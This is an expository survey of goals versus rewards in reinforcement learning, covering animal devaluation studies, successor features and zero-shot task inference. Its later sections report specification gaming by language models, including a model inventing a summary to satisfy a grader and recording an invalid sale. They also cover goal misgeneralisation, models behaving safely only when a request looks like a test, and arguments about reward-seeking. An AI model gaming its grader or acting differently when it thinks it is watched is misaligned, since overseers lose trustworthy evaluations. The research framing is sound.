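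The results were better in River Swim, where an agent must keep swimming right despite random setbacks to reach a large reward, or can turn back for a tiny one. Q-learning on the original problem did better in short rivers, but goal-conditioned Q-learning on the converted problem matched or beat it in longer ones. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversion can help exploration over long distances. It may, but the goal-conditioned method was still Q-learning with a reward of 1 at $g_+$, so the result is not evidence that special goal-reaching techniques caused the improvement. Zheng and colleagues themselves report no "positive sign" in their preliminary experiments for using goal-reaching algorithms to solve reward problems in general.

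A conversion can be very useful when the new problem has better solvers than the old one. In Keyder and Geffner's tests, the best general planner that guarantees an optimal plan solved 78 converted problems, while the best specialised planner solved 71 of the originals. Among planners without that guarantee, a general one found the best plan for almost 90% of 110 converted problems, while the best specialised planner did so for 34 of the originals. Other researchers had found that an earlier version of the conversion made planning worse. Keyder and Geffner attribute this to a planner whose estimates led it to give up every soft goal, and to the order of the added actions not being fixed, which left many equivalent plans to search.

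The converted problem differs most from ordinary goal-conditioned learning in how well knowledge can be reused. An agent that has learned to move around the corridor can use the same knowledge to reach cell 2 or cell 5. But if a designer changes the constant reward in the earlier example from 0.8 to 0.3, the probability of entering $g_+$ on each step falls from 0.08 to 0.03, and what the agent has learned about reaching $g_+$ is out of date. Nothing in the agent's input indicates this change, because its stated goal is still $g_+$. An agent that learned the movements and the reward separately could keep what it learned about the movements and replace only the reward, but the conversion merges the two.

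## What happens when the task changes

When an agent learns values from a reward, those values combine information about how the world works with information about what is rewarded. If the reward then changes, the values are wrong even though the world works as before. This is a common argument for explicit goals, since an agent that takes its goal as an input only needs a different input. But rats also adapt to changes of this kind without being given instructions.

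### Moving the reward

Suppose an agent has learned to walk right in the five-cell corridor, and the designer then moves the reward from cell 5 to cell 1. A run now ends when the agent reaches either cell. The agent's old values still rise from 0.729 in cell 1 to 1 in cell 4, so from cell 3 it walks right and gets nothing. With $\alpha = 1$, this failure lowers only $V(4)$, to 0. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $V(4)$ falls only to 0.9, and it takes seven failures to fall below 0.5. Until the old values fall, the agent follows them away from cell 1, the only place where it could discover the new reward.

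A goal-conditioned value function has a separate value for each pair of cell and goal:

| Goal given to the agent | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

When the goal changes from 5 to 1, the agent reads the other row and turns round on its next move. This works only if the agent has already learned about cell 1 as a goal, perhaps by relabelling its failed runs, and somebody tells it about the change. The input must also be able to describe the new task. An agent that accepts only cell numbers can't take the instruction "spend half your time at each end".

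### Latent learning and devaluation

Psychologists argued over whether a rat that runs a maze has learned where the food is or only a sequence of turns. As Dolan and Dayan (2013) recount in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, stimulus-response theorists believed that reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a movement, while Edward Tolman thought that rats learn a map. In experiments on latent learning, rats explored a maze without a reward. When researchers later added one, these rats learned to reach it faster than rats that were new to the maze. A temporal-difference learner would have learned nothing from exploring, because without reward all its corrections are zero.

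Another experiment used thirsty rats that had no shortage of salt. Some pressed a lever for water and others for a sodium solution. Researchers then deprived both groups of salt and let them press their levers, which no longer delivered anything. The rats that had earned sodium pressed more, so they had learned that the solution was salty even though they didn't need salt then.

In 1981, Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams tested the reverse case, in which an outcome loses its value. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then paired eating the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, until the rats ate fewer pellets. For a comparison group, they kept the pellets and the illness apart. When both groups could press the lever again, but it delivered no pellets, the rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the comparison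 group.

The final test had to withhold the pellets. If the lever had still delivered them, a rat could have learned from the taste that pressing now had a bad result, and even the corridor agent can learn that way. Without pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that the lever gives pellets, and that the pellets are bad. An agent that stores only how good it is to press can't combine them.

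Training can remove this flexibility. In a 1982 study by Adams, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after the reward was devalued, but rats that had earned 500 did not. Dolan and Dayan call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on knowing what an action leads to and on wanting that outcome now, whereas a habit depends on past reinforcement, regardless of the outcome's present value. They also describe two experiments with people. In one, volunteers ate a food until they wanted no more, and then less often chose the action that had earned it. In the other, volunteers with little training responded to devaluation, but those with extensive training did not.

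Animals do not always start with goal-directed action and then shift to habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats showed a significant devaluation effect after 16 training sessions but not after two or eight, and the effect was weaker after extended training. But briefly trained animals are often flexible. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less if they had just had 45 minutes to fill up on the flavour it earned.

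Dolan and Dayan connect habits with model-free learning, which stores values as the corridor agent does. They connect goal-directed action with model-based learning, which predicts outcomes and then evaluates them. Experiments on brain damage support the idea that the two systems are partly separate. Damage to one part of a rat's striatum, a region deep in the brain, leaves behaviour goal-directed even after long training, while damage to a neighbouring part produces habits early in training. Having both systems makes sense because planning is flexible but slow, and habits let an animal act quickly with little computation.

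These experiments are good evidence that animals store knowledge separately from its current value. They are much weaker evidence for stated goals, because the rats discovered through hunger, salt shortage or illness that their needs had changed.

### The cost of a new goal for people

People can also adopt a goal from somebody else, but using it takes extra mental work. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) asked volunteers to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, a correct answer produced an abstract image that had been labelled "goal" at the start of the trial, and a wrong answer produced one labelled "nongoal". In the image blocks, the volunteers had to mentally turn the stated goal into a reward before they could learn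 from it.

They could, but they learned less well than with points, even when the goal image stayed the same for a whole block. The first experiment, with 54 people, also varied the number of goal images per block from one to four, and learning got steadily worse as the number rose. People were equally good at recognising a goal image when it appeared, so they hadn't just forgotten what they were looking for. Molinaro and Collins think that keeping track of several goals uses working memory that learning also needs.

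People might also simply confuse the images more when there are more of them. The second experiment, with 51 people, therefore kept the number of images constant and changed how easily a rule could summarise them. In easy blocks, a single feature, such as a filled shape, identified every goal image. In hard blocks, people had to consider shape, colour and fill together. They learned the keys better in the easy blocks. People also reacted faster to goal images when they came back later in the experiment, averaging 316 milliseconds compared with 422 earlier.

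Molinaro and Collins conclude that people compress a familiar set of goals into a simple reward function that they can apply automatically. They leave open how the brain does this, and the abstract images used as goals in the experiments are very different from the goals people care about. But the results fit the view that people given a stated goal still learn from something like reward, which they work out from the goal. The results also suggest that changing goals often makes learning less efficient, because people have to hold each new goal in mind until it becomes familiar.

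### Predictions that don't contain a reward

An artificial agent can keep its knowledge separate from reward by learning a world model, which predicts the next state after each action. When the reward moves to cell 1, an agent with a model of the corridor can search through possible moves and find that two steps left from cell 3 will earn it, without changing the model. The search can take a lot of computation, because with two actions per step there are more than a million possible sequences of 20 actions. A planner can reduce this work by detecting when different sequences lead to the same cell.

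O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, argue that reasoning backwards from a goal is more tractable than projecting every choice forwards. If the goal is to reach cell 1, a planner would first find that cell 2 leads there, then that cell 3 leads to cell 2. This is an advantage of having a specific goal, because a reward spread over many states gives no obvious place to start.

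The agent can avoid searching if it stores the successor measure, its discounted distribution of future states under a given policy. Suppose that runs in the corridor never end and that moving right from cell 5 leaves the agent there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted numbers of future visits from cell 3 are:

| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
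| Always go left | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin at each step | 1.80 | 2.20 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 1.80 |

Each row adds up to 10, and dividing by 10 gives the successor measure as probabilities. To find a policy's value for any reward that depends on the cell, the agent multiplies each number by that cell's reward and adds the results. With a reward of 1 for each step that ends in cell 5, always going right is worth 9. If the reward moves to cell 1, the same row gives a value of 0.

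That 0 is correct, but it doesn't help the agent choose its first move. Suppose the agent goes left once from cell 3 and then returns to its old policy of going right. It still never reaches cell 1, so both first moves are worth 0. The agent can use predictions from one policy to evaluate that policy for every reward, but those predictions may not be enough to find a good policy for each reward. The problem is worse if the agent learned only from its own walks to the right, because it has no experience of cell 1.

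Successor features summarise future visits by features instead of counting every state. If $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of state $s$ and $\psi(s,a)$ is the discounted total of those features that the agent expects after action $a$, then a reward of $\phi(s)^\top w$ gives

$$Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after that action and $w$ contains the weights that define the task. The car that learned minutes and litres separately works in this way, and a new fuel price changes only $w$.

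An agent can also keep predictions for several policies. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes generalised policy improvement, in which the agent considers all its learned policies when it chooses each action. In the corridor, it picks the move with the best prediction under any of them. With only "always left" and "always right", it can handle a reward at either end, and it can also do better than either policy alone. If each step that ends in cell 3 earns 1, an agent that starts in cell 3 and follows one policy earns 0, because it walks away and never returns. With generalised policy improvement, the agent compares the predictions again after every move, so it goes back and forth between cell 3 and a neighbouring cell, which is worth 4.74.

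### One representation for many rewards

Storing predictions for every useful policy is impractical in a large world. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed forward-backward learning, in which networks learn a family of policies and their predictions before anyone specifies a reward. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ represents where the agent is going, and the backward network $B(x)$ represents a possible destination $x$, which consists of a later state and the action taken there. The task vector $z$ is a list of numbers that identifies both a task and a policy for it.

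Let $M(x \mid s,a,z)$ be the successor measure of policy $z$, and let $\rho(x)$ be the share of $x$ in the training data. The networks learn to satisfy

$$\frac{M(x \mid s,a,z)}{\rho(x)} \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(x)$$

Multiplying both sides by $\rho(x)\,r(x)$ and adding over all $x$ gives the value of action $a$ for reward $r$, up to a constant factor:

$$\sum_x M(x \mid s,a,z)\,r(x) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad \text{where } z_r = \sum_x \rho(x)\,B(x)\,r(x)$$

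The agent turns a new reward into a task vector $z_r$ by averaging $B(x)$ over its data, with each $x$ weighted by its reward. It can then follow the policy for $z_r$, which picks the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, without any more planning or training.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) that the vectors must contain at least as many numbers as there are pairs of state and action to give an exact answer for every reward. That means only ten numbers for the corridor, but infinitely many for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Shorter vectors always leave some rewards for which the predicted values can be arbitrarily wrong, and a larger network doesn't fix this.

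Training is also circular because the policy depends on the forward network, which has to predict where the policy leads. Each change to one therefore changes what the other should be. The standard proof that such learning converges doesn't apply, although it may still converge. In an environment with only three states, the prediction error was still about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

Their simpler method, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts only where the policy that collected the data leads. The agent then picks the best action for the new reward, assuming it will return to the old policy afterwards. If a coin-flipping agent collected the data in the corridor and the reward is in cell 1, going left from cell 3 is worth 2.45 and going right is worth 1.16. Left is also better in every other cell, so a single improvement produces the best policy. If the data came from an agent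 that always goes right, the method fails, as the successor measure did above.

In the three-state environment, the simpler method's errors fell below one in a million within 40,000 steps, though its target is easier because it never changes. Zheng and colleagues then compared both methods with earlier ones on simulated robots. These were zero-shot tests, in which the agent receives a new reward after training and has to act without learning further. The table gives average returns for the first three rows and success rates in per cent for the others:

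| Robot and task | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Moving one cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The one-step version beat the original on average in eight of ten domains, often narrowly, and the reported average improvement in zero-shot performance was 24%. It still failed almost completely at moving a cube when it received the state directly. Some of the methods that did better on goal-reaching tasks learn distances to goals explicitly. For now, an agent that prepares for every reward may be worse at reaching a particular state than one built for that purpose. One step of improvement may also not be enough. For example, an agent that acts at random on a cliff path often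 falls, so its data make the path look dangerous even to an agent that could walk it carefully.

### Working out the new task

Even if the agent knows a suitable policy, it still has to identify the new task. Most zero-shot methods start with states that somebody has labelled with their rewards, and many choose the task vector whose reconstructed rewards have the smallest squared error. That vector can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose the agent in the corridor has only two features, a constant and the cell number, and the reward is 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. The best-fitting straight line gives cells 1 to 5 rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent walks past cell 4 and stays in cell 5.

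Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, start from the usual fit and adjust the task vector to widen the gap between states with high and low rewards. They prove that the lost value depends on the product of two errors, one in the reconstructed reward and one in the states the agent visits. A badly reconstructed reward is therefore harmless if it still leads the agent to the right states. The adjustment improved 18 of 20 tasks in one set of simulated robots and 42 of 45 in a set for humanoids. The rewards in all these tasks vary from state to state instead of marking only success. With forward-backward learning, the adjustment raised success in a medium-sized maze from 77.5% to 88.8% but lowered it in one of the larger mazes from 51.5% to 45.7%. It also can't help the agent with two features, because that agent's reconstructed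 reward is a straight line, which is always highest at one end of the corridor.

Often nobody has labelled the states. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the agent finds the task by trying one of its policies, observing the reward and then picking another. The agents in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) keep track of which rewards are still plausible and choose policies by assuming the most favourable of them. They identified and optimised an unfamiliar reward within a handful of runs. They were never given a stated goal, and used the rewards they received to choose from a large stock of behaviour learned beforehand.

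### The single-lifelong-task reply

Silver and colleagues reject the premise that tasks change. As they see it, an animal has one lifelong task, in which the world changes but the reward, such as relief from hunger, stays the same. No agent can store in advance what it would need in every possible life, since one born in the Arctic meets polar bears and one born in Africa meets lions, so it has to keep adapting to keep its reward high. By this standard, the corridor agent failed because it was a poor maximiser that never allowed for the reward moving.

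This reply explains the rats' behaviour fairly well. Their interest in staying healthy was the same before and after the lithium chloride, but they had learned a new fact about the pellets. A reward maximiser needs more than stored values to handle this case, so the reply supports agents with some knowledge of outcomes. "Reward Is Enough" is compatible with this conclusion because it leaves open how the agent works.

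A user who changes their mind is a harder case, because the world can look the same before and after. Silver and colleagues let people supply the reward by pressing a thumbs-up button, filling in a questionnaire or commenting in words. The reward is then always the user's approval, and the user's current wish is a hidden part of the environment. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 and the user wants it to go to one end of the corridor, with either end equally likely. If the agent has to find out which end by trying, it needs two moves half the time and six the other half, for an average value of $(0.9 + 0.59)/2 \approx 0.75$. If the user tells it which end, the value is 0.9.

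In both cases the agent can be a perfect maximiser of one reward, but in the second it hears an instruction and acts on it, so it has a goal-conditioned policy. Under the reply, therefore, stated goals are part of what the agent observes and it has a reason to follow them, but they are still needed. If there were a thousand possible wishes, an agent that had to guess would need about 500 attempts on average, while an instruction would take one sentence.

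The closest test of whether training on reward produces such an adaptable agent comes from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one within a few attempts, using the rewards it receives. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents on 10,000 variations of a simulated walker, with different bodies, joints and ground friction, and rewarded them only for walking forwards. The agents handled new bodies well and coped with the closely related tasks of standing and running, but they failed to follow rewards for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch.

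Grigsby and colleagues also built a hybrid, MetaBFM, which learns from the available rewards and separately makes reward-free predictions like those of successor features. When it followed its trained reward response, it matched the ordinary agents at walking. When it instead used the reward-free predictions to infer the new task, it walked forwards less well but kept improving on unfamiliar tasks well beyond the two attempts it had in training.

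These agents adapted to changes in the world but not to changes in what people wanted from them, a distinction the single-task reply is meant to remove. Silver and colleagues could answer that an agent rewarded only for walking throughout its life never needed to crouch, and that a wider range of requests would have made it more flexible. In a grid of coloured cells, agents trained on more rewards did adapt better to new ones. But this approach requires somebody to provide enough varied requests during training, and Grigsby and colleagues started from the problem that designers can't foresee every objective.

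Reward-free learning has the opposite weakness. In the same grid, agents that learned without rewards adapted to new rewards in one layout, but their performance collapsed when training covered several layouts, because they couldn't tell which one they were in. A humanoid trained under varied wind and gravity likewise followed recorded human movements less accurately than one trained without the variation, in tests within the training range of conditions. Adding a component that estimates the current conditions recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. After training on 45 tasks with a robot arm, the hybrid failed at all five new manipulation tasks in both modes, but it could still learn to reach hidden targets, a new objective that needed only familiar movements.

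### What flexibility requires

After the task changes, an agent needs both knowledge that is still correct and a signal of what is wanted now. A stated goal provides only the signal. An agent that knows the whole corridor but doesn't know that the reward has moved walks right. One that has learned only how to reach cell 5 may also walk right, even when told "cell 1", because it hasn't learned anything the instruction refers to.

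The animals in Dickinson and Adams's experiment adapted in response to illness, and the zero-shot agents adapted after a few rewarded runs, so flexibility doesn't require a stated goal. People who know what they want and can describe it will usually find it far easier to state a goal than to label a set of examples. But when the wish is the kind that Silver and colleagues describe as "I'll know it when I see it", rewarding examples may be the only option. The same agent can accept both, as in Touati and Ollivier's method, where the task vector can come from observed rewards or from a description such as a target state.

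Amir and colleagues question whether any knowledge can be independent of goals. Someone crossing a busy road attends to the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi at the same spot attends to which vehicles are free. All routes to a park are equivalent for someone who only wants to get there, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the ones that pass a café. On this view, a change of goal can change what counts as a state, and an agent that has grouped all the routes together can't tell which ones pass a café just because its reward changes.

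This is a serious problem for the idea that one representation can serve every reward, and it is consistent with the proof that vectors of limited length must fail for some rewards. But knowledge doesn't have to suit every reward to be independent of the current one. The thirsty rats learned about the salt in their water before they had any use for it, and they used that knowledge when their needs changed.

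## From the intended goal to the goal the agent learns

Giving an agent an objective takes two steps. Someone has to write the objective down, and training has to produce an agent that pursues it. The first step fails if the written objective doesn't match the intended goal, which is what the designer or user wants. The second step can fail even when the written objective is right, because the agent may learn a different goal that earned the same rewards. The learned goal shows in the agent's behaviour in new situations.

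### How well people write goals and rewards

Researchers often assume that goals are easier to write than rewards. Rani and colleagues tested this on paid online participants, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen of them watched videos of three tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car delivering a passenger and charging its battery. After each video, they wrote an objective that should produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward. Goals were again lists of facts, and rewards were tables of scores that could, for example, give 50 points if the task ended with the robot holding the suitcase.

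| Version of the study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that become false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, no scores for actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The typical mistake in the main study was to include a condition in the goal that is true only partway through the task. A participant would watch the robot pick up the suitcase, carry it and put it down, then include "the robot is holding the suitcase" in the goal. No plan can satisfy that goal, because the robot can't finish with the suitcase both in its grip and on the floor. These participants were describing a procedure, which suits a reward table better because it can give points for picking the suitcase up.

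Once the videos showed which facts became false, the difference almost vanished. The shares were 73% and 67%, a difference of one answer, with only 15 answers of each kind. Rani and colleagues conclude from the last version that scoring actions had helped people write rewards. It is hard to tell whether it had, because the share of correct rewards was higher without action scores than with them, and this version used only one of the three tasks.

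The marking also favoured rewards somewhat. A goal was marked wrong if it left out a necessary fact, but a reward could be marked right even if it rewarded other behaviours as much as the one in the video. Without these ambiguous rewards, the main study's figure for rewards falls from 47% to 38%, still about twice the figure for goals.

Participants nevertheless strongly preferred goals. On average, they took 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward, and rated the mental demand at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. In the main study, 87% found goals easier to specify. Participants also seem to have felt more successful with goals, even though fewer of their goals than rewards were correct, so ease of writing is a poor guide to accuracy.

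In the reverse task, another 15 people read a goal or a reward and picked which of three videos it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, a difference of one answer in 45. Neither the time taken nor the mental demand differed significantly.

This is decent evidence that ordinary people can write simple rewards, but it doesn't show that rewards are a good way to express a wish. The participants had just watched the behaviour they had to produce. Someone with a wish usually has an outcome in mind and leaves the behaviour to the agent, so the videos may have encouraged the procedural thinking behind most of the mistakes. Each task also had only six or seven facts and no randomness, and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops.

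### What a written objective leaves open

Excluding loops removes one of the main ways a reward goes wrong. Suppose a table gives 10 points whenever the robot picks up the suitcase and 50 for ending the task with the suitcase at the door, which takes four more moves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, delivering the suitcase is worth $10 + 50 \times 0.9^4 \approx 43$. Picking it up and putting it down forever is worth $10/(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 53$, so the robot never takes it to the door.

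A target state has no bonus for the agent to collect repeatedly, but it doesn't restrict what the agent does along the way. "The suitcase is at the door" is still true if the robot has dragged the suitcase through wet paint. The user can add "the suitcase is clean", but such conditions only cover harm that is still visible at the end, and frightening the cat on the way may leave no trace. A reward can penalise events along the way, but it requires the designer to choose more numbers, which they might get wrong.

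When an agent scores well on the written objective by doing something its designer didn't intend, researchers speak of specification gaming or reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) gives a formal version from 2022: a written reward, or proxy, is hackable if it ranks some policy above another policy that is better by the true reward. A goal that counts only complete success can have this flaw too. Suppose the goal is a tidy kitchen, and the agent gets 1 if everything is tidy and 0 otherwise:

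| Policy | Worth to the user | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy everything | 10 | 1 |
| Tidy all but one shelf | 9 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin between everything and nothing | 5 | 0.5 |

Among the first three policies, the score never ranks a worse one above a better one. But it ranks the coin flip above tidying all but one shelf, even though the user would much prefer the latter. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a general theorem that, if the agent can randomise freely, any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable unless the proxy or the true reward is constant. The best policy in the table is still to tidy everything, so the flaw matters for agents that can't do that reliably, which includes most agents during training.

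Language models now provide many examples. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model has to complete a set of tasks from text files, one of which is empty. The prompt explains that the scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and invented a summary of an article it had never seen. In another setting, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

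Every leading model tested exploited the scoring at least occasionally in most of the settings. In each of four pairs of models, the second model came from the first through further training that included reinforcement learning, and it exploited the scoring 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Telling a model not to use a particular exploit, or letting it give up on the task, reduced the cheating substantially but didn't end it.

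### Goals written as programs

People's tendency to describe steps isn't always a mistake, because the steps are sometimes part of the goal. Someone playing at throwing a ball into a bin doesn't just want the ball to be in the bin. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, collected goals of this kind by asking people to invent a single-player game with a score, set in a simulated child's bedroom. They then translated all 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Every program contains preferences, which describe how to play, and a scoring rule. It can also include instructions for setting up the room and conditions that end the game. A simplified version of the ball game looks like this:

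```
preference THROW:
    once:   player is holding the ball
    hold:   ball is moving and player is not holding it
    once:   ball is lying still inside the bin
scoring:
    1 point for each completed THROW
```

"Once" means the condition must be true at one moment, and "hold" means it must stay true until the next condition is met. A computer can run the program on a recording of someone's play and calculate the score. A player who places the ball in the bin by hand gets no points, because the ball never moves freely, but a player who stands over the bin and drops it still gets one. To close this loophole, the program can require the player to stand on the rug, and some participants' games did restrict where the player could throw from.

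Davidson and colleagues counted 126 distinct structures in the programs, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, while half of the structures appeared only once. People therefore seem to build unusual goals largely from familiar pieces. They also relied on everyday knowledge of physics. Their goals included throwing balls and stacking blocks, but never stacking balls.

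To test whether the language captures what makes a game seem human, Davidson and colleagues built a generator that learned to score the human games above randomly damaged versions of them, then searched for new programs with high scores. One hundred people rated human and generated games without knowing which was which. Ratings for human games and generated games of a similar type did not differ significantly on any of the seven qualities measured, including fun, creativity and how human-like a game seemed. When generated games were unlike any of the human games, raters found them harder to understand and less fun to play than human games, probably because individually sensible parts didn't always make sense together.

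These results show that short programs can represent a wide range of human goals, though Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the goals into programs probably lost something. The study examines how people invent goals, not how well an agent could learn from the programs. Such a program fits both sides of the dispute over reward, because it describes the desired outcome in parts that a person can read and change, and it also produces a number, as a reward function does.

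Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that turning a goal directly into a reward function loses this structure. Their objection is different from the expressivity theorems, because it applies even when a perfect reward function exists. In Davidson and Gureckis's slides, *Goals in RL*, they list what a representation of goals should provide:

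- abstraction, so that a goal can refer to "a ball" instead of one particular ball;
- extension in time, so that it can cover a sequence of events;
- composition, so that people can build new goals from old ones;
- grounding, which connects the parts of the goal to what the agent observes.

They say that reward functions can be combined mathematically, but their meanings don't combine in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for a ball in the bin and another gives 1 for a block on the desk. Adding them doesn't produce the goal "ball in the bin and block on the desk", because the agent gets half the points for doing either and may stop there if the other is too much work. Multiplying them does produce "and", but only because both rewards are 0 or 1. Neither operation produces "first the ball, then the block", whereas a programming language can express both "and" and "then" directly.

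Reward functions are easier to ground than sentences or programs. A reward already depends on states that the agent reaches, whereas a sentence is easy to write but hard to connect to camera images. A program falls between the two, since someone has to supply a test for each of its basic terms, such as "in the bin". Davidson and Gureckis leave open whether supplying these tests is practical across many environments.

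### Whether reward becomes the agent's aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that deep reinforcement learning will generally not produce agents whose main aim is reward, although that is the simplest outcome to expect from successful training. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. Such an agent would seize the button that delivers its reward if it could.

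The argument starts from how reward enters training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the algorithm changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $G$ is the return that followed action $a$ in state $s$, and the gradient is the direction that makes this action more likely in this state. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go left or right, its policy consists of one adjustable preference for each move, and $\alpha = 1$. If it goes right and gets a return of 1, its probability of going right rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If it gets nothing, the probability stays at 0.5. The return sets the size of the change, but the agent doesn't need to observe the return or represent it in any way.

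Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the agent later works out what the button does, its training will already have strengthened many tendencies to deal with rubbish and none to press buttons. An agent that cares about rubbish also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would turn it into an agent that cares about the button and leaves the rubbish where it is.

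Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red door, training selects for reaching red doors as much as for seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the highest return, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough. An agent in the real world never does. Most people, for example, never try cocaine, so they never learn how rewarding it is.

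*Demand characteristics*, a 2026 restatement of this view, likewise compares reward to dopamine, which reinforces behaviour whether or not a person understands the chemistry. Turner also concludes that reward is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a measure of how good outcomes are. This doesn't have to conflict with Abel and Ho's view of rewards as notation for preferences, because rewards can express preferences that the trained agent doesn't end up with. The reward-is-enough hypothesis could also still be true, because an agent's abilities may all help it get reward even if it aims for food, tidy rooms or red doors.

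Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the best objection in the comments on Turner's essay. If a system understands the world well, the policy "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to earn more reward than "try to complete the task", because no practical reward matches the task perfectly. Gradient descent should therefore favour the first policy over time. Lukas Finnveden added the case of training on human feedback, where an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what will make the person give a high score.

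Steven Byrnes replied that a slight advantage might not be enough. Early in training, reward and task completion may coincide, so the agent could come to want either or both. Other features of the algorithm might then favour the simpler aim, and a clever agent that already cares about the task might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Turner later limited the essay to agents that learn a policy directly, since a planner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward is aiming at reward by design. Turner also said that agents built from a pretrained language model still needed to be analysed, and this has since become the most important case.

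### Goals that fit the same rewards

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had shown earlier in 2022 that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. They trained an agent on video game levels where it earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran skilfully past the obstacles to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities outside its training conditions but pursues a different goal.

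The reward matched the intended goal, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards gave the agent no reason to prefer one goal to the other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes further cases. An agent that always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze in training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent needed keys to open chests, and trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels where keys were plentiful, it collected all of them, although it could use only half. A third learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert, and kept following when the leader went in the wrong order, despite getting negative rewards.

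The usual remedy is to train on situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, for instance by moving the coin. But if the coin is elsewhere in only 1% of levels, an agent that always goes right still succeeds 99% of the time, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned in a level and what it could have earned. This agent's regret is as high as it can be in the rare levels, so an algorithm that minimises the worst regret would concentrate on them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a 2025 study that compared this approach with ordinary reward maximisation as a way to reduce goal misgeneralisation. Both methods need the rare levels to be in the training data, so somebody has to think of moving the coin.

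Language models can learn from similar coincidences. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models trained on harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. The models learned to use the style as a cue, behaving safely when a request looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like ordinary use.

### What reward-trained language models pursue

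In every training task, the model earns reward by getting a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. A model that works out what the grader rewards will do well in all of these tasks. Adding more varied tasks doesn't expose this strategy, because the model can predict what the grader will reward there too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tell such a model from one that does what its developers or users want.

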